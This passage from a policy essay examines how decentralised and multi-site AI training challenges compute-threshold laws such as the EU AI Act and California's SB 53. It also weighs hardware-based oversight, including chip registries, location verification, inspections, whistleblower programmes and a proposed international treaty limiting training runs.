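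Even if the coordinator were a frontier developer, it probably wouldn't be a large one. Covenant AI's revenue is almost certainly far below $500 million, and independent contributors' revenue wouldn't count towards it because they are not affiliates. At the server prices used earlier, 10^26 operations would cost more than $300 million, even before counting the efficiency lost by using many replicas. A revenue test would therefore miss such a project, but it would be caught by a cost test like the one in SB 1047, which covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The EU's fines don't depend on revenue in the same way, because the €15 million maximum applies even to a provider with no turnover.

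In a contest like Teutonic's, each winner improves on the last winner's model. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute. If each winner added a tenth to the total, 25 winners could take a model from 10^24 to more than 10^25 FLOP without any of them exceeding a third. The Commission could respond that they were all working on behalf of the contest's organiser, whose total would include every winner's compute. Without an organiser, it would be hard to say who had crossed the threshold.

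### Models whose weights nobody holds

The hardest case is the kind of network that Long and colleagues propose, in which no participant can ever collect the full weights. Neither legal definition requires holding the weights, so this design doesn't remove responsibility by itself. In California, the person who initiated the training would still be the developer. In the EU, offering a model through a website or a programming interface counts as placing it on the market. A company that sold access to the network under its own name could therefore be the provider, if it had also developed the model or had someone else develop it.

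If the founders were anonymous and users queried the network directly, without going through a company, the EU could try to treat the participants collectively as a "body". A business that built a product on the model would have its own duties for that product, but it would become the model's provider only in special cases, such as when the original developer had clearly excluded use in the EU.

Finding a responsible party would not make the duties enforceable either. The European Commission can order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market, but a founder with no control over the network could do neither. Such a network couldn't use the open-source exemptions because it can't publish its weights. Before training starts, the law could still apply to the people who write the code and recruit contributors, since they have control at that stage.

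### Splitting a run to avoid the rules

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that decentralised training could make these laws easy to avoid. His article followed the 2024 veto of SB 1047. His main example is a "know your customer" rule, which requires data centres to identify clients who buy enough computing power to train a large model. A developer could stay below the limit at each data centre by dividing its run among several, and Ball thinks three or four might be enough.

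Ball considers a run on millions of personal devices unlikely, and in 2024 he doubted whether developers could split a run between data centres with different owners. The Covenant-72B run has since shown that they can, at least on a small scale. Ball expects progress because large companies, startups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from better methods.

The argument works against limits that apply to each facility, but not against the thresholds in the AI Act or SB 53. Suppose a developer splits a training run of 10^26 operations equally among four data centres. Each performs 2.5 × 10^25, which is below a customer limit of 10^26. The developer has still used the full amount, and its duties are the same as if all the chips had been in one building. To avoid those duties, it would also have to conceal the run or give regulators a false figure.

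Ball argues more convincingly that splitting a run makes it less visible to governments. A developer that wants to break the law may be harder to catch if no data centre has to report it. Pistillo and colleagues mention monitoring computing use below the thresholds as one way to find developers who divide or outsource their runs. They also warn that data centres could move to countries with weaker rules. Detecting such evasion depends on what governments can learn about chips and data centres.

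### When algorithms improve

Compute thresholds would also become outdated as algorithms improve, even if every developer used a single data centre, because reaching a given capability would take less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect on language models as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in two and a half years. Improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can have the same effect as a further 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Ball gives the example of 8-billion-parameter models that matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months.

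This could bring dangerous capabilities within reach of decentralised runs below the thresholds. However, small projects don't automatically keep up with the best methods. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute as LLaMA-2-70B, its 2023 counterpart, while the nine-month estimate would have predicted roughly a twelfth. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair test of the trend, but the comparison suggests that a decentralised project can fall well behind it.

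Updating the threshold would fix this problem, but not hidden runs or uncertain responsibility. The Institute for Law & AI considers updating perhaps the most important element of any AI policy. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it because they bring more small developers above the threshold. Some researchers suggest adjusting compute for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate this.

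## Monitoring chips and data centres

Compute thresholds work well for developers that report their training runs honestly. To catch a developer that doesn't, governments need independent information about its chips or data centres.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why this seemed feasible. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or data set at almost no cost, but only one user at a time can have a chip's computing power. They identify four properties that make hardware easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Low-bandwidth training weakens mainly the first:

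| Property | Why hardware has it | Effect of low-bandwidth training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large runs need thousands of chips, usually in a huge building with its own power and cooling | Weaker, because the chips can be spread over many smaller sites |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it | Unchanged for each chip, but no single owner can stop a run with many contributors |
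| Quantifiability | Chips are countable and have known speeds | Unchanged for chips, though it is harder to tell which ones are working together |
| Concentrated supply | Very few companies can design or make advanced chips | Unchanged |

A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers in 2020. TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Low-bandwidth methods don't change this concentration or reduce the number of chips that training needs.

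Low-bandwidth training methods undermine one of the controls that Sastry and colleagues considered, limiting how fast chips can exchange data with each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such controls, cites a warning that network limits are "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

Detection also had limits before low-bandwidth methods existed. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, so governments would need reports from the operator. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any such monitoring to protect privacy. Home graphics cards would therefore go unmonitored, which matters little as long as a frontier training run would need millions of them.

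### Many sites or many owners

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that policy debates often confuse two developments. They call multi-site training "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the chips and nobody has central control. By that definition, none of the large runs described so far was fully decentralised, because a company coordinated each one.

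One of the three main risks the paper discusses is the spread of capabilities, since more groups could build and own advanced models. Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether this would be bad overall. It could also prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, and they think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier, as these models have so far. A group that wants a capable model can get much further by starting from one that a company has released, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3. Decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped releasing their weights.

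Another risk is that a developer could weaken oversight by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, as Ball also argues. The companies might notice if they compared records, but that would mean sharing customer information with competitors. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks was moving too slowly.

The third concerns shutting a model down. Even when a model's weights are public, running it for many users takes specialised chips, and most of them are in data centres that authorities can reach. A peer-to-peer network that both trained and ran the model would remove that point of control. Long and colleagues also acknowledge this problem.

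### Open runs and secret runs

A regulator can learn about an openly advertised volunteer run from the news, without monitoring hardware. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis announced their runs, recruited contributors in public and published the results. It is harder to establish who is legally responsible for a run and whether anyone can stop it. In these cases a company could have stopped the run, for instance by closing the service that admitted new machines. Once the weights are public, though, stopping the run no longer takes the model out of circulation.

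The organisers of a secret training run can't advertise for volunteers, so they would have to buy or rent the chips themselves. At frontier scale, only governments and very rich companies could do that. The features that make volunteer training hard to control, such as thousands of independent chip owners, also make it hard to keep secret.

In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, called fears about detection overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even when each company's sites were combined. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already knew which customers rented large amounts of computing power. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI and also interviewed for the article, thought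 that training a frontier model on ordinary computers over the internet was almost impossible.

None of the three appears to have published a revised view since. Their argument about cost has held up well, because decentralised runs are still far below frontier scale. Erdil's technical objection looks weaker because Epoch AI later concluded that such training is feasible in principle. Transformer also argued that linking many sites would require huge amounts of new fibre, which would be easy to notice. That argument is less convincing now that Google has trained a model across four US regions at connection speeds that existing networks can often provide.

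The article's main caveat was reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and so could be easier to spread over small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic and warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that controlling AI compute would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. This objection is strong against monitoring every computer but weaker against monitoring data-centre chips, because few companies make them.

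### A treaty that would limit training

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty led by the United States and China. Its rules for new training runs are:

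| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Covenant-72B, Consilience, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall in the middle band, so each would have needed approval.

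The treaty would also require all but small clusters of AI chips to be in monitored facilities. Its definition of a cluster includes chips that work together over a network, wherever they are. A large volunteer run on machines in people's homes would therefore break the rules even if its total compute stayed within the limits.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of sensitive information. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise each year's progress would let developers do more with the permitted amount of computation. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

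MIRI's 2026 assessment, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that distributed training could let a developer exceed limits like these, though with some loss of efficiency. It recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower programmes and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters.

### Registering chips

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip. Few companies make these chips, so the record could begin at the factory. It would show when one owner was accumulating a large stock, even across many buildings, and when chips went missing. This makes a registry more useful for monitoring distributed training than looking for large data centres. But it would not show what the chips were doing or whether many small owners were working together.

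A registry that covered only new chips would miss the millions already in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so these older chips would matter even if they soon made up only a small share of the world's computing power, as some people argue they will. Their treaty would have governments look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and intelligence work.

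Monitoring would mainly reduce the privacy of companies and governments, whose chip holdings reveal much about their plans. Sastry and colleagues warn that systems for controlling computing power could leak secrets or concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. Exempting home computers would avoid most of the intrusion on individuals.

As of December 2026, no country appears to have a law establishing a general chip registry. Malaysia may come closest. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

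### Counting memory and linked sites

Instead of tracking every chip, governments could require owners to register large clusters. MIRI originally defined a cluster by its chips' combined computing speed and how they were connected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on total memory.

Memory is useful to measure because it limits the size of the replica a site can hold in DiLoCo and similar methods. MIRI estimates from a simulation that the new limit would force someone hiding a frontier-scale run to use several times as many sites, giving inspectors and informants more chances to discover it. The lower limit would also bring more small companies and universities into the system, although they pose little risk.

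No law in force seems to require registration based on memory, but the United States has begun to count computing power across sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls within the US Commerce Department, introduced a rule on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

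Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sites are linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data between them as a unified whole. Biden's revoked order counted only the chips within one data centre.

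This is the closest current law comes to dealing with multi-site training, but it has large gaps. It doesn't cover a US company training its own model, or volunteers with no connection to a restricted country. It's also unclear whether independently owned sites that exchange an update every half hour would count as a unified whole.

The rule places a considerable burden on trade. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises suppliers to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, and whether those customers train models for anyone else. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters must report these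 exempt shipments every month.

### Verifying where chips are

Location verification checks whether a chip is still in the country where its owner is supposed to keep it. In the method that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay:

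**greatest possible distance = delay × signal speed ÷ 2**

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it isn't in mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

Verifying chips' locations would help to catch smuggling, which often happens when a shell company imports chips legally and then sends them on. It would do much less to reveal distributed training, because a chip can be where it should be while taking part in a prohibited run, and its location doesn't show which other chips it is working with. The method is most useful for keeping a registry accurate.

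The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for advanced chips sent abroad. Companies could use signals from the chips, inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The act would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Location verification was likely to become law, but it was not yet required because Congress had not passed the bill.

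Opponents worry about privacy and trade. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the bill rules out requiring a kill switch. That protects owners but limits enforcement, because the government could learn that a chip had been diverted without being able to turn it off. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, told reporters that he plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate.

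The trade objection is that foreign customers may buy other chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the bill to satellite export controls he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Earlier export bans could explain those sales, so they don't show what effect location checks would have. But if customers did move to Chinese chips, supply would become less concentrated, and concentrated supply is the property of hardware that low-bandwidth training weakens least.

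The US semiconductor industry's association has also called the required technology "potentially infeasible". This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's products. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026, the company announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly 1% of the world's AI computing power if they are typical data-centre chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

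### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors with access to the chips could check whether a facility was training a new model or running an existing one, which registries and location checks can't show. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, because they don't expect remote checks to be reliable enough. The treaty would also allow its leading members to demand visits to suspicious sites, where inspectors might find evidence of a connection to a wider network.

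Inspections would be the most intrusive of the measures. Inspectors could see trade secrets or military work, and rival governments would have good reason to fear espionage. Routine visits to private homes would be even harder to justify, and Scher and colleagues regard monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable. No current law appears to provide for such inspections. Nvidia plans to visit customers after delivery to check that its chips are still there, but that is a company policy and concerns only the chips' location.

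Whistleblower programmes rely on insiders to report illegal training. A large secret network would need many technicians to set up and maintain its sites, and any of them could report it. An informant could also explain what a run was for, which a list of chips wouldn't show. Rewarding informants doesn't require monitoring ordinary owners or restricting sales, so this measure probably affects privacy and trade the least. But it depends on insiders realising that the work is illegal and trusting the authorities to protect them.

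The US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026. The bill would offer financial awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation to people who report export control violations (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The House of Representatives still had to approve it (Senator Warner's office, 2026), and there is no sign that it had become law by early December. Even if enacted, it would cover distributed training only if the run involved breaking export rules.

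### Methods that change faster than rules

Rules on computing power can take years to agree. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. By December 2026, the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for about 19 months. In that time, Covenant AI started and finished its 72-billion-parameter run, and Google published Decoupled DiLoCo.

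MIRI's treaty shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. Scher and colleagues originally chose a connection speed that they considered too slow for training large models. MIRI added the memory limit five months later, long before any government had begun to negotiate the text.

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limits, as they weaken the thresholds in existing laws. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP that took four years to negotiate would allow models as capable as those that needed about 8 × 10^25 FLOP when negotiations began, roughly four times the computation estimated for GPT-4.

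Rules should last longer if they depend less on current training methods. A limit on connection speed or on the size of one building is based on those methods. A rule that covers any chips working together, like the treaty's definition of a cluster, would still apply when the methods change, although someone would have to prove that the chips were connected. Records of who makes and buys advanced chips depend even less on the training method. They would become less useful if many more companies learned to make such chips, or if frontier training became possible on ordinary home computers.
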